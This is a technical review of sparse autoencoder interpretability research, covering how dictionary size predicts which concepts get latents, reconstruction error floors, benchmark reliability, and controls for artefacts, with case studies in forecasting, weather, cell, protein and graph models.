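In a language model, researchers can't count the true features a dictionary recovers. They can still predict which named concepts will get a latent and how much of the activation vectors the dictionary will leave unexplained. Once they have a dictionary, they can also check whether its latents are artefacts of the method, though each check rules out only some kinds of artefact.

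### How common a concept has to be

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) trained dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million latents on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet. Even the largest dictionary had latents for only about 60% of London's boroughs, although the model could name them all.

To find out which concepts get a latent, they tested 100 to 200 single-word concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. For each concept, they gave the model a phrase containing it and picked the five latents most active on the last token. Claude described what each latent responds to, and a person judged whether any description singled out the concept. They estimated the concept's frequency by counting its name in text similar to the dictionary's training data.

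Common concepts almost always had a latent, and very rare ones usually didn't. In all three dictionaries, a concept had an even chance of having a latent at a frequency slightly below

$$p_{50} \approx \frac{1}{M_{\text{live}}} ,$$

where $M_{\text{live}}$ is the number of latents that fired at least once in a sample of 10 million tokens. When Templeton and colleagues multiplied each frequency by $M_{\text{live}}$, the curves for the three dictionaries nearly coincided.

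The three dictionaries had about 1.0, 2.7 and 12 million live latents, so a concept has an even chance of having a latent in them if it occurs about once in 1.0, 2.7 and 12 million tokens, respectively. A concept that occurs once in 5 million tokens is too rare for the two smaller dictionaries but probably has a latent in the largest. For a concept that occurs once in 100 million tokens, an even chance would require about 100 million live latents. If 65% of latents were dead, as in the largest dictionary, that would mean training nearly 290 million.

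One plausible explanation for the rule is that a dictionary covers the most common concepts. If a concept's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank, as is roughly true for words, the rarest concept covered by $M$ latents has a frequency proportional to $1/M$. If frequency were instead inversely proportional to the square of rank, a dictionary with ten times as many latents would cover concepts 100 times rarer. The rule may therefore not apply to features that don't correspond to single words.

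The count of live latents is also uncertain. A latent that fires on one token in 12 million has a 43% chance of never firing in a sample of 10 million, so some latents that looked dead may only have been rare. The dictionary's training data was also very similar to the model's, so the results can't separate the effect of a concept's frequency in one from the effect of its frequency in the other. Training a small dictionary on text that mentions certain rare concepts unusually often would help to separate the two effects.

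Synthetic data allow a rough test of the rule. In the experiment with uneven firing rates in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, the rule puts the cut-off at one in 3,200 inputs. It therefore predicts 54% recovery, the share of features that fired more often than that. TopK recovered 43%, which is fairly close, but the other designs recovered 7 to 9%, which would imply a cut-off of about one in 35. A forecaster should therefore fit the constant to the training method rather than assume it is close to 1.

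A concept without its own latent can still be present in the reconstruction. Templeton and colleagues point out that a latent for large cities that aren't capitals and another for places in New York State would together identify New York City.

### What larger dictionaries still leave out

Reconstruction error also falls predictably with dictionary size, but perhaps not to zero. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI fitted it with a power law plus a constant, according to Shi and colleagues. Engels and colleagues found the same form for one layer of Gemma 2 9B, where the unexplained share of the variance was about

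$$0.186 + 2.708\,M^{-0.317} .$$

This gives an error of 31% for 16,384 latents, 22% for a million and 19% for a billion. Using ten times as many latents halves the part of the error that depends on dictionary size, but a constant 18.6% remains. That constant is extrapolated beyond the sizes tested, so the error might fall further in a very large dictionary or with another training method.

Gao and colleagues suggested that the constant comes from a part of the activations with no sparse structure. In support of this, they trained dictionaries on random Gaussian vectors, which have no structure. Ten times as many latents reduced the size-dependent error by only about 9%, compared with 45% for activations from GPT-2. We can't infer from the constant how many features the model has, because no theory connects it to the ratio of features to dimensions.

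The residual, $\mathbf{h} - \hat{\mathbf{h}}$, can be partly predicted from the activation vector. Engels and colleagues fitted a linear map to do this. Averaged over coordinates, it explained 15% to 72% of the variance, depending on the dictionary. It explained less for larger dictionaries and for those with more active latents. A second linear map predicted the squared length of the residual much better, explaining 70% to 95% of its variance.

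A residual can be predictable even if the dictionary missed no features. If a dictionary found every feature but made every reconstruction 10% too short, the residual would be a tenth of the activation vector, and a linear map would predict it perfectly. When Engels and colleagues trained new dictionaries on the two parts of the residual, the dictionaries left 54% of the variance unexplained in the predictable part and 59% in the rest. The predictable part is therefore only slightly easier to break into sparse components.

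The most useful finding for forecasting is that dictionaries of different sizes make their largest errors on mostly the same tokens, so a researcher can train a small dictionary and use its errors to predict where a large one will fail. If the number of active latents stays fixed as the dictionary grows, the predictable part of the error shrinks while the rest stays about the same.

The share of variance a dictionary leaves unexplained is a poor guide to how much of the model's behaviour it misses. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Gurnee and colleagues that divided each concept's vector into two parts, one of which held about 6 to 7% of the variance. Swapping that small part with another concept's put the second concept among the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the much larger remainder.

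### Which scores track known features

Most claims that a latent represents something real rest on benchmark scores, so the reliability of those scores matters for every check below. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited the main ones in SAEBench, the standard collection of tests:

- Automated interpretability: one language model describes when a latent fires, and another uses the description to predict its firing on new text.
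- Sparse probing: a classifier has to identify a property such as the language of a text from one or a few latents.
- RAVEL: an edit to the latents should change one fact about something, such as the country a city is in, but leave other facts alone.
- Spurious correlation removal: researchers remove the latents for a misleading cue, such as gender, and measure how much less a biased classifier relies on it.
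- Targeted probe perturbation: removing the latents for one category should damage the classifier for that category but not the others.

Chanin ran each test five times on the same dictionary for Gemma-2-2B, changing only the random seed. Scores from two single runs must differ by about 3.9 standard deviations for the difference to be reliable at the 95% level. To find out which scores reflect how closely a dictionary's latents match the true directions, Chanin also trained 35 dictionaries on the synthetic data of *SynthSAEBench*. The last column shows how well each score's ranking of these dictionaries agrees with their ranking by actual match to the true directions. A value of 1 means the rankings are the same, and 0 means they are unrelated.

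| Score | Smallest reliable difference | Rank correlation with known truth |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, one latent | 0.035 with 5 datasets, 0.004 with 113 | 0.48 to 0.70 |
| RAVEL, overall | 0.004 | Not testable on synthetic data |
| Automated interpretability | 0.016 | Not testable on synthetic data |
| Spurious correlation removal, 10 latents removed | 0.031 | 0.65 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 500 latents removed | 0.086 | −0.64 |
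| Targeted probe perturbation, 500 latents removed | 0.039 | 0.60 |

Sparse probing came out best, but good dictionaries all score about the same on it. With 16 latents, almost every trained dictionary identified single features with over 99% accuracy, even though their average cosine similarity to the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

Chanin recommends against using the last two tests in the list. At the standard setting, which removes 10 latents, spurious correlation removal ranked a perfect dictionary below 11 of the 35 trained ones, and targeted probe perturbation had almost no correlation with the truth (−0.03). Removing 500 latents raised the second test's correlation, but also raised it for features that the dictionaries were too small to include. In real models, with 500 latents removed, scores on both tests fell as training continued, which would imply that training made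 the dictionaries worse.

The comparisons in the table account only for noise from repeating a test on the same dictionary. Retraining the dictionary adds more variation. Chanin compared four versions of the Matryoshka design, with three training runs each. Only 7 of 34 scores reliably distinguished the versions, and 4 of those measured reconstruction. On several other scores, a different version did best in each of the three runs. A small improvement in one run is therefore weak evidence for a new design.

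### Dictionaries with random directions

An easy first check is to compare the dictionary with one that couldn't learn its directions freely. *Sanity Checks* did this for Gemma-2-2B with three kinds of control. The first kept the decoder directions at their random starting values, and the second did the same for the encoder. The third let each decoder direction move only as long as its cosine similarity to its starting direction stayed at 0.8 or above. Training adjusted everything else as usual.

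The controls scored close to fully trained dictionaries, with 0.87 against 0.90 on automated interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing and 0.73 against 0.72 on RAVEL. If Chanin's noise estimates apply here, the interpretability gap is real but small, and the probing gap is too small to measure reliably with single runs.

However, no single control matched the trained dictionary on everything. The control that scored 0.69 on probing had a fully frozen decoder and scored only about 0.55 on RAVEL. The control that scored 0.73 on RAVEL had a decoder that could move a little, and it scored 0.66 on probing. Training also made a clearer difference when the classifier could use five latents. The trained dictionary then scored 0.85, and the controls scored at most 0.80.

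Latents in the partly frozen decoder could also have learned a good deal, despite their random starting directions. A random direction in 2,304 dimensions is almost perpendicular to any given feature, but rotating it towards that feature until its cosine similarity to the starting direction drops to 0.8 gives it a cosine similarity of 0.6 to the feature. With a stricter limit of 0.95, which allows a similarity of only about 0.31 to the feature, the RAVEL score was 0.68 and the probing score 0.64. The stricter version is the better control, and it keeps most of the performance.

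A high score on these tests is therefore weak evidence that a dictionary has found the model's features. The paper presents its results as a criticism of the tests, and they don't imply that the trained latents are meaningless. More demanding tasks can distinguish trained dictionaries from those with a frozen decoder. Shi and colleagues report that a frozen decoder did much worse than trained dictionaries when Makelov and colleagues used a few latents to control how GPT-2 identifies the indirect object of a sentence.

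### Dictionaries for untrained networks

Another control trains dictionaries on an untrained language model. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) took Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, replaced their weights with random numbers, and trained dictionaries on the resulting activations.

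In many settings, latents from random networks scored about as well on automated interpretability as those from trained models. The gap was wider for the smallest models and narrower for the largest. A random network still gives the same word a similar vector each time, so a dictionary can find a latent for that word. In a control where each token got a new random vector every time it appeared, scores fell to about chance. Much of the interpretable structure therefore seems to come from the text.

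A latent of this kind can be real in the sense that it matches a property of the text, but the network didn't learn to compute it. Heap and colleagues found some evidence of this difference by counting how many distinct tokens activate each latent. In trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, while in random models most still responded to only one or a few. But the control with random token vectors had the widest variety of all, so a wide variety doesn't prove that a latent represents an abstract feature.

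Trained and random networks are easier to tell apart when the properties to be recovered are known. Shi and colleagues report that dictionaries for a trained chess model scored 0.48 on coverage of board properties, against 0.11 for a random network. For reconstructing the whole board, the scores were 0.85 and 0.01. An auditor using this control should therefore choose properties that the network has to compute rather than ones visible in single words.

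### Agreement between training runs

If a latent depends on the random numbers at the start of training, it probably isn't a basic unit of the model. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK dictionaries of 16,384 latents each on the same layer of GPT-2. They counted a latent as reappearing in another run if that run had a latent with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but most latents reappeared in either almost all of them or almost none.

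Other studies report anywhere from 30% to 94% agreement between dictionaries. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, cite an overlap as low as 30% for standard ReLU dictionaries, but their own TopK dictionaries for language models had an average similarity of 0.80 between matched latents. Shi and colleagues report that Leask and colleagues found a match in a second run for 94% of the latents in a small dictionary of 3,072. The studies differ in design, dictionary size and how they measure agreement, so a forecaster can't simply average their results.

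Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing unstable latents from the reconstruction did much less damage than removing stable ones, even though they removed four times as many unstable latents to make up for how rarely those fire. Unstable latents were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. They were also more likely to respond to spelling. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their descriptions but only 11% of the descriptions of stable latents. GPT-5 classified latents as stable or unstable with 88% accuracy from the descriptions alone, so a researcher with only one dictionary can guess which latents would reappear.

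Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable latents, as a group, occupy much the same part of activation space in every run, so they aren't necessarily noise. One explanation is that each run divides the same information among its latents differently, much as two people can describe a position on a map using axes at different angles. But that part of the space has an effective dimension of about 450 to 500, out of GPT-2's 768, so knowing that a feature lies in it doesn't narrow down the feature's direction much.

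In Choi and colleagues' synthetic tests, higher agreement between runs went with better recovery. Song and colleagues found the same in a smaller test with 16 features in eight dimensions. TopK reached an average similarity of 0.97 to the true directions, compared with 0.63 for ReLU, and each method's agreement between runs ended at about the same value as its similarity. The dictionaries had the correct size, which nobody can guarantee for a language model.

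The runs also have to start from different random values. Shi and colleagues describe a design that seemed stable because every run started from the same values. With independent starting values, its advantage disappeared.

### Agreement between dictionary sizes

A latent that reappears in every run at one dictionary size can still split at another. In the three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet, the smallest had a single latent for San Francisco, the next had two, and the largest had eleven. The larger dictionaries also had latents for earthquakes with no counterpart among the nearby latents of the smallest. Splitting a latent and adding a new one both improve the reconstruction, so a lower error could come from either.

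Leask and colleagues moved latents from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. Adding the latents that had no close match in the smaller dictionary reduced its error by about 10%, which shows that the smaller dictionary had missed some information. They then trained a second dictionary on the 49,152 decoder directions of a GPT-2 dictionary. With only 2,304 latents, about four of them active at a time, it explained 55% of the variance in those directions. Many latents therefore seem to be combinations of a smaller set of parts.

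The parts may not be the model's own units, because Leask and colleagues analysed the decoder directions without testing how the model uses them. But both experiments show that dictionary size affects what counts as one feature. A researcher who reports the number of latents about a topic should therefore also report how that number changes with $M$.

### False discoveries among thousands of latents

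Someone who searches a large dictionary for latents related to a topic will find some by chance. If none of 32,768 latents had anything to do with sentiment, a test at the usual 5% level would still flag about 1,600 of them. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) addresses this with knockoffs, artificial copies of the latents' activations that have the same correlations as the originals but are generated without using the sentiment labels.

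A classifier then predicts the sentiment of each sentence from the originals and the copies together. Each latent's score $W_j$ is the size of its own weight minus the size of its copy's weight. For an irrelevant latent, positive and negative scores are equally likely, so the number of strongly negative scores gives an estimate of how many strongly positive ones are false. The method selects latents above the lowest threshold $t$ that satisfies

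$$\frac{1 + \text{number of latents with } W_j \le -t}{\text{number of latents with } W_j \ge t} \le 0.1 .$$

Enkhbayar applied this method to the 512 most active latents of a dictionary for Pythia-70M, using 4,096 sentences from film reviews. It selected 129 latents, which satisfies the formula only if at most 11 latents had equally strong negative scores.

The 10% limit on false discoveries is only approximate, because Enkhbayar generated the copies from a normal distribution, while real latents are often exactly zero and never negative. Choosing the most active latents also leaves out most of the rare ones.

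Enkhbayar goes too far in concluding that the other 75% of the latents represent noise or spurious correlations. A latent for French or dates could be a real feature that has nothing to do with sentiment. Two latents that carry the same information about sentiment could also both fail, because neither adds much to the other. And a latent that mixes several features would pass if one of them was related to sentiment. Knockoffs are good for removing chance findings from a search, but they can't establish that a latent is a single feature or that the model uses it.

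### Interventions

To test whether the model uses a latent, researchers have to change the latent and observe the effect. This check requires the most resources, so it makes sense to save it for latents that have passed the others. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) shows why a good match in direction isn't enough. Bal trained dictionaries on a toy model that represented 22 features in eight dimensions. In a good dictionary, every feature had a latent whose direction matched its own with a cosine similarity of at least 0.90, ignoring sign. But for two of the 22 features, that latent never fired when the feature was present, so removing it had no effect. In a deliberately poor dictionary, this happened for 17 of the 22.

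Some of these failures come from features that point in opposite directions. A latent can match both features in such a pair if we ignore the sign, but it can fire for only one of them, because latents can't be negative. Monitoring the latent won't reveal the other feature, but moving the activation vector along the latent's direction can still increase or decrease that feature. Comparing directions with their signs would catch this problem without an intervention.

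Bal also tested a published dictionary for GPT-2 against 83 concepts. Only seven had a matching latent, and one of those latents was inert. With only seven matches, the true rate of inert latents among them could be anywhere from under 1% to almost 60%.

Interventions can also identify which latent has absorbed a missing feature. Shi and colleagues describe a latent in Gemma-2-2B that fires on most words starting with S but not on "short". Removing a different latent, specific to the word "short", sharply reduced the model's preference for S as the first letter, while removing any other latent had little effect. This is direct evidence of absorption in a language model. Across many dictionaries, the average absorption rate in this spelling task reached about 35%, and it was higher for larger and sparser dictionaries.

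Even a successful intervention needs a random control, because the RAVEL results show that nearly random directions can produce edits as precise as those of trained latents. Interventions on single latents also miss the residual, the part of the model's activations that the dictionary doesn't reconstruct. Shi and colleagues report that, in small models, removing the residual severely disrupts circuits built from latents.

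### Steering and the choice of latents

Poor results from an intervention may reflect a poor choice of latent. In 2025, a benchmark called AxBench compared ways of steering a language model towards a concept, and dictionaries did worse than simple alternatives such as prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, reply that the benchmark chose its latents using automatic descriptions. They instead compared latents with the tags people had given to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. They removed latents with little direct effect on the output, then kept the 50 best pairs of latent and tag.

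Steering Gemma 2 9B with these latents worked almost as well as LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains few parameters, but not as well as prompting. Dictionaries could steer the model whether they had many active latents or few. At least some latents therefore have the effects their labels suggest, and automatic descriptions had made the dictionaries look worse than they were.

The comparison favours dictionaries in two ways. Jørgensen and Hansen chose a separate steering strength for each latent, while the original benchmark used one strength for all. They also started from the latents that best matched a tag, whereas someone who needs to steer towards a particular concept may find that the dictionary has no good latent for it. Their result is good evidence that useful latents exist, but we can't infer from it how often a given concept will have one.

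## How the predictions fare in other kinds of model

Researchers have also trained dictionaries on models of weather, cells, proteins and other subjects, whose inputs and widths are very different from those of language models. Researchers could use these models to test the theory over a wider range of conditions, but they would need a count of the features, which most of these studies lack.

### Flat performance in small forecasting models

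The clearest negative result comes from Yıldırım's transformers for time series. The models take the last 336 values of a series, split into overlapping patches of 16, and forecast the next 96 to 720. Each has one layer with 32 to 256 hidden neurons. Yıldırım trained dictionaries with 0.5, 1 and 4 times as many latents as neurons, then ran the models on the dictionaries' reconstructions instead of the real activations. Across eight benchmarks, the forecast error differed by an average of only 0.214% between the smallest and largest dictionaries. Yıldırım concludes that competitive forecasting doesn't require superposition.

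On many of the benchmarks, this comparison couldn't have shown much because the layer has little effect on the error. In the 16 settings that use data from electricity transformers, removing the whole layer raised the error by at most 8.3%, and in two of them the error fell slightly.

The test is more informative for electricity consumption, where removing the layer raised the error of 96-step forecasts by 131%. A dictionary of 128 latents raised it by 3.3% and one of 1,024 latents by 2.9%, so both preserved about 98% of the layer's contribution. This is good evidence that 128 latents are enough to capture most of what this 256-neuron layer does. But for 336-step traffic forecasts, the larger dictionary preserved 90% of the layer's contribution and the smaller one only 76%. This difference is hard to see in the average of 0.214% because the layer contributes little to those forecasts.

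Average error is also poor at detecting rare features, which are the ones the toy models put in superposition. If a feature occurs in one forecast in a thousand and losing it doubles that forecast's error, the average error rises by about 0.1%, less than half the difference that Yıldırım treats as negligible.

Traffic is the only benchmark that fits Yıldırım's abstract, which describes large parts of the bigger dictionaries as inactive. On the other seven benchmarks, at least 93% of the latents in the largest dictionaries fired at some point. The largest dictionaries also reconstructed the activations with 5% to 48% less squared error than the smallest, so they captured additional structure, though it made little difference to the average forecast. Splitting common features into narrower ones would produce the same pattern.

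Yıldırım also multiplied the activity of the ten most active latents by five. The forecasts moved by 0.031 on average, in units where each series has a standard deviation of 1. For 96-step weather forecasts, the shift was about 15% of the average absolute error, and the largest shift, for electricity, was about 23%. These effects are hard to call small without the same test on neurons or random directions. Even small effects would be weak evidence against superposition, since Bal found latents with no effect in a toy model that uses superposition. A model with only a few features should, if anything, depend more on each one.

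An easy task and a lack of superposition could both be part of the explanation. Yıldırım's one-layer models roughly match published three-layer ones on several benchmarks, and so does a linear model Yıldırım cites, which has about 10,000 parameters. If the task rewards only a few features, the toy models predict that each can have its own dimension. The results fit this prediction, but they would fit equally well if the model had many rare features that don't show up in the average error. A better test would be to narrow the layer until the forecasts got worse, because features have to share dimensions only when there are too few for each to have its own.

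### When every latent seems to matter

Large forecasting models appear to give the opposite result. In *Dissecting Chronos*, Mishra (2026) trained TopK dictionaries on Chronos-T5-Large, a 710-million-parameter model that converts each value of a series into one of 4,096 tokens. The dictionaries had 8,192 latents, with 64 active at a time, for activation vectors of width 1,024. Mishra ran 392 tests, each removing a single latent, and the forecast error rose in every test.

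This perfect record is less impressive than it looks. In 200 of the tests, all at the last encoder layer, the error rose by an average of 2.37 with a standard deviation of only 0.03. It would be strange for 200 different features to matter almost equally. When Mishra removed latents cumulatively at the same layer, the error went from 3.59 to 3.58 by the time 200 were gone. Nearly all of the 2.37 most likely comes from replacing the real activations with the dictionary's reconstruction, which every test does.

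The evidence is better in the middle of the encoder. Removing 64 latents there raised the error from 2.61 to 25.32, so at least some of them matter. But removing just one latent raised it by as much as 38.61, more than removing 64 together. These tests used only 256 stretches of data and four sampled forecasts for each, so the numbers may be very noisy.

Mishra also labelled latents by comparing their activity with artificial series that contained known trends, cycles and jumps. About 60% of latents at the last encoder layer received a label, but only 17% did across all six sites. At the middle layer, 1,024 latents received the label "upward level shift", which suggests either that features were split across many latents or that the label is very broad.

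The two forecasting studies are compatible. Chronos was trained on many kinds of series, which probably makes specialised features more useful, but it is also much wider than Yıldırım's models. Mishra studied the residual stream, whereas Yıldırım studied the hidden neurons. Even within Chronos, the share of active latents rose from 4.8% at an early layer (about 390 latents, fewer than the layer's 1,024 dimensions) to 54% at the last encoder layer (about 4,400). Some latents may be inactive because of poor training, but the site within a model could matter as much as the subject it models.

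### Latents against neurons in the same model

If a model stores a feature in a combination of neurons, a good latent should detect it better than any single neuron. MacMillan and Ouellette (2025), in *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, tested this on GraphCast, Google DeepMind's weather model. GraphCast represents the atmosphere as a network of 40,962 points, each with a 512-dimensional activation vector. The researchers trained dictionaries of 2,048 to 16,384 latents on 40 years of weather and compared single latents with single neurons on labelled maps of extreme events.

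The best latent in one dictionary detected tropical cyclones with an F1 score of 0.48, against 0.01 for the best neuron. This is a large practical difference, but MacMillan and Ouellette go too far in calling the neuron essentially a random predictor. Points without a cyclone outnumber points with one by about 10,000 to one, so a neuron that flagged 90% of cyclone points and only 1% of the others would still get an F1 score of 0.02. The best neuron could therefore be useless as a detector and still carry a good deal of information about cyclones.

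For atmospheric rivers, which are long bands of moist air, the best neuron scored 0.30 and did better than one of the dictionaries. MacMillan and Ouellette suggest this is because atmospheric rivers are closely related to water vapour. For blocking events, in which a weather pattern stays in place for days, no latent scored above 0.1. So a dictionary's advantage varies a great deal between concepts, even when the layer, width and dictionary are the same.

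Frequency doesn't fully explain which concepts get a latent either. Under the rule that fitted Claude 3 Sonnet, a concept needs to occur at roughly one point in 4,096 to have an even chance of getting a latent in this dictionary. Cyclones occur at only about one in 10,000, yet the dictionary has a latent for them, perhaps because they produce unusually strong activations.

*Mechanistic Interpretability of Antibody Language Models Using SAEs* (Haque, Turnbull and colleagues, 2025) shows that a dictionary's advantage over neurons can depend on whether a test uses single units or all of them together. A classifier that used all the latents identified which region of an antibody a position belongs to with 99% accuracy, and one that used all the neurons reached 98%, so the dictionary added almost no information. But the best latent for one binding region fired only there, while the best neuron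 fired all along the sequence.

Comparisons in other models mostly favour latents. Templeton and colleagues found that 100 random latents for Claude 3 Sonnet were easier to interpret than 100 random neurons. *Beyond Black Boxes* (2025) reports that in a transformer trained on brain recordings, the median latent responded to 40% of the visual stimuli, compared with 90% for the baseline units. But TopK and L1 dictionaries are meant to produce selective units, so selectivity alone doesn't show that the latents match the model's features.

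Some comparisons change both the method and the model. In *PairSAE*, Migliorini, Rontogiannis and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries of 16,384 latents on Boltz-2, which predicts how proteins fold and bind to other molecules. A single latent reached an F1 score of at least 0.5 for 24% to 29% of known protein properties, while a single neuron did so for 0.8%. But the neurons came from ESM-2, a different protein model, so the gap could reflect differences in what the two models represent rather than any benefit of the dictionary.

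### Why counting latents doesn't establish superposition

The boldest claim of superposition outside language comes from models of gene activity in single cells. In *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, Kendiukhov (2026) trained TopK dictionaries on every layer of two such models, Geneformer and scGPT. For Geneformer, 99.8% of the latents were "invisible" to singular-value decomposition, which finds the perpendicular directions along which data vary most. Kendiukhov took this as confirmation of massive superposition.

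The test can't support that conclusion. Kendiukhov counted a latent as visible if its cosine similarity to one of the top 50 directions exceeded 0.7. Suppose Geneformer had no superposition, with 1,152 perpendicular features in its 1,152 dimensions. The squared cosines between any direction and the features would then add up to 1, so at most two could exceed 0.7², or 0.49. The 50 directions could therefore make at most 100 features visible, and at least 91% would be "invisible" even without superposition.

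Kendiukhov also reports a 70-fold compression, but he gets this figure by dividing 82,525 latents from 18 layers by the 1,152 dimensions of a single layer. Each layer has its own activation vector and about 4,600 latents, four times its width, because he chose dictionaries of that size. With dictionaries twice as large, the same reasoning could have produced a 140-fold compression.

His reconstruction results are better evidence of sparse structure. With 32 latents active at a time, the Geneformer dictionaries explained 77% to 85% of the variance, compared with 31% to 38% for the top 50 directions. A dictionary has an advantage because it can use different latents for each input, so the comparison supports sparsity but does not show that the features outnumber the dimensions.

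### Recognising a concept without controlling it

About half of Geneformer's latents matched an entry in at least one of five biological databases. Kendiukhov then tested whether the latents also capture which genes control which others, using cells in which experimenters had suppressed a single gene. Suppressing the gene changed the activity of at least one latent in 92 of 100 cases. But the latents that responded matched the known targets of only 3 of 48 transcription factors, which are proteins that switch other genes on or off.

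Kendiukhov trained another dictionary on cells from more tissues to check whether the first one's training data was at fault. The number of matches rose from three to five, out of 48, but none of the original three was among the five, which suggests that many of these matches are due to chance. He concludes that the model lacks the regulatory knowledge. That may be right, but the dictionary could also have missed it, and the reference list of targets is incomplete. A supervised probe on the original activations could help to show whether the model lacks the knowledge or the dictionary missed it.

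Haque and colleagues found a similar gap between recognising a concept and controlling it. TopK latents identified which gene segment an antibody came from, but amplifying them didn't reliably make the model generate that segment. Latents from ordered autoencoders, which learn broad features first, did change the output in the intended direction. This may be because the TopK latents fired mainly on the segment itself, when the model had already started generating it, while the ordered latents fired more broadly along the sequence. The ordered dictionaries were also only a quarter of the size, so we can't attribute the difference to the ordering alone.

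GraphCast provides the strongest positive result of this kind. MacMillan and Ouellette increased or decreased the cyclone latent by up to 50% during forecasts of Hurricane Ida, and the predicted storm strengthened or weakened with it. Except at the largest increase, the storm kept roughly the same path, and its winds still matched its pressure differences as physics requires. GraphCast must use the latent's direction, or something closely related to it, when it predicts storms. MacMillan and Ouellette didn't report the same experiment with an unrelated latent, which would show how specific the effect is.

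A dictionary trained on a GraphCast with random weights also had latents that followed daily and yearly cycles, so those patterns come at least partly from the weather data. But most of these latents fired in fixed regions of the globe, while latents from the trained model followed weather patterns more closely. Some latents in the trained model followed the layout of GraphCast's grid. Such latents may accurately describe the activations but contain no information about the weather.

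### Overlap when there is room to spare

Graph neural networks, which process items connected by links, provide the best test of the theory because researchers can choose the concepts. In *Superposition in Graph Neural Networks*, Pertl, Xuanyuan and Liò (2025) trained small networks to detect 16 concepts and varied the width of the last layer. They used labels to estimate each concept's direction, so their results don't depend on a dictionary.

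As the layer widened, the overlap between directions fell, rose near a width of 16, and then fell again. Pertl and colleagues explain the rise by two competing effects. Extra width gives existing concepts more space but also lets the network represent additional ones. The toy models include both effects, but the formula for the critical width fits poorly. About one concept is present per graph, so $k\ln(n/k)$ predicts that the layer will represent every concept at a width of about 3. The formula assumes that many features are active at once, so it does not apply to these networks.

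A second experiment is harder to reconcile with the theory. The networks had to recognise four shapes (triangles, squares, pentagons and hexagons) and had 16 dimensions, enough for each shape to have its own. Yet in 44% to 88% of training runs, depending on the architecture, at least two shapes, often triangles and squares, had nearly parallel directions, with an absolute cosine above 0.9. Triangles and squares occur together in 31% of the graphs, less than the 39% expected by chance, so co-occurrence doesn't explain the overlap.

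Pertl and colleagues attribute the overlap to how the networks compute. Each layer combines information from neighbouring points, and detectors for similar shapes reuse many of the same short paths. This isn't superposition, because the networks have fewer features than dimensions. A forecaster who used only the number of features, their firing rates and the width would have missed the overlap completely.

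A network may also use fewer dimensions than its nominal width. In some runs, the final ReLU set certain dimensions to zero on every graph. Features may then have to overlap even when $m$ exceeds $n$. One can detect this before training a dictionary by measuring how many dimensions the activation vectors occupy.

Experiments on image models give the theory some support. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) summarises work by Hollard and colleagues on image networks with fewer than 1.5 million parameters, where designs with narrow bottlenecks increased the overlap between features. The toy models also predict an increase, but these experiments don't test the toy models' formulas.

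Dictionaries for image models also find recognisable concepts. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) cites several studies that recovered object parts, textures and other attributes. It adds that causal tests are harder with images than with text because they often need pairs of pictures that differ in a single attribute. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) treats each latent as a hypothesis to test by changing the model's activations. The additive model may be too simple for images. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) studies concepts in the image model DINO and proposes a Minkowski geometry, in which activations are sums of points from several regions rather than sums of fixed directions.

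### Would the theory have predicted these results?

The table compares the results. Where the true number of active features is unknown, it gives the dictionary's L0 instead. Dashes mark missing values. The ratings in the last column are rough judgements of how well each test could distinguish real features from artefacts or, for the graph networks, measure overlap.

| Domain | Input | Width $m$ | Sparsity | Dictionary size $M$ | Finding | Strength of test |
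|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting, small models (Yıldırım) | 336 values, in patches of 16 | 32–256 | $k$ unknown; L0 about 1–10 in largest dictionaries | 16–1,024 | Larger dictionaries barely change forecasts | Weak for rare features |
| Forecasting, Chronos (Mishra) | One series, 4,096 possible tokens | 1,024 | $k$ unknown; L0 set to 64 | 8,192 | Some middle-layer latents matter | Weak; shared reconstruction error |
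| Weather (MacMillan and Ouellette) | Global grid at 0.25°, 37 pressure levels | 512 | $k$ unknown; L0 set to 16–256 | 2,048–16,384 | One latent detects and controls cyclones | Fairly strong for cyclones |
| Cells, Geneformer (Kendiukhov) | About 2,000 genes per cell | 1,152 | $k$ unknown; L0 set to 32 | 4,608 per layer | Half of latents match databases, but few match gene regulation | Weak for superposition, moderate for regulation |
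| Cells, scGPT (Kendiukhov) | Up to 1,200 genes per cell | 512 | $k$ unknown; L0 set to 32 | 2,048 per layer | 31% of latents match databases | Weak |
| Proteins (Migliorini and colleagues) | Proteins with bound molecules | — | — | 16,384 | Latents detect 24–29% of properties | Moderate; neurons from another model |
| Antibodies (Haque and colleagues) | Antibody sequences | 512 and 1,536 in two of three models | $k$ unknown; L0 set to 32 | 32 times the width | TopK latents recognise genes but don't steer | Moderate |
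| Images (*Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders*) | Image patches | — | — | — | Latents give testable explanations | Moderate; uses interventions |
| Graphs, 16 concepts (Pertl and colleagues) | 20 points, 16 types | Varied around 16 | About 1 concept per graph | None | Overlap falls, rises, then falls | Strong for overlap |
| Graphs, four shapes (Pertl and colleagues) | Number of links at each point | 16 | 2.5 shapes per graph on average | None | Directions overlap despite spare room | Strong for overlap |

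Eight of the ten rows give a width, but only the two graph rows also have a known number of features and a known sparsity, and neither of those involves a dictionary. So no row can be used to test the full forecast, from the statistics of the data to what a dictionary recovers.

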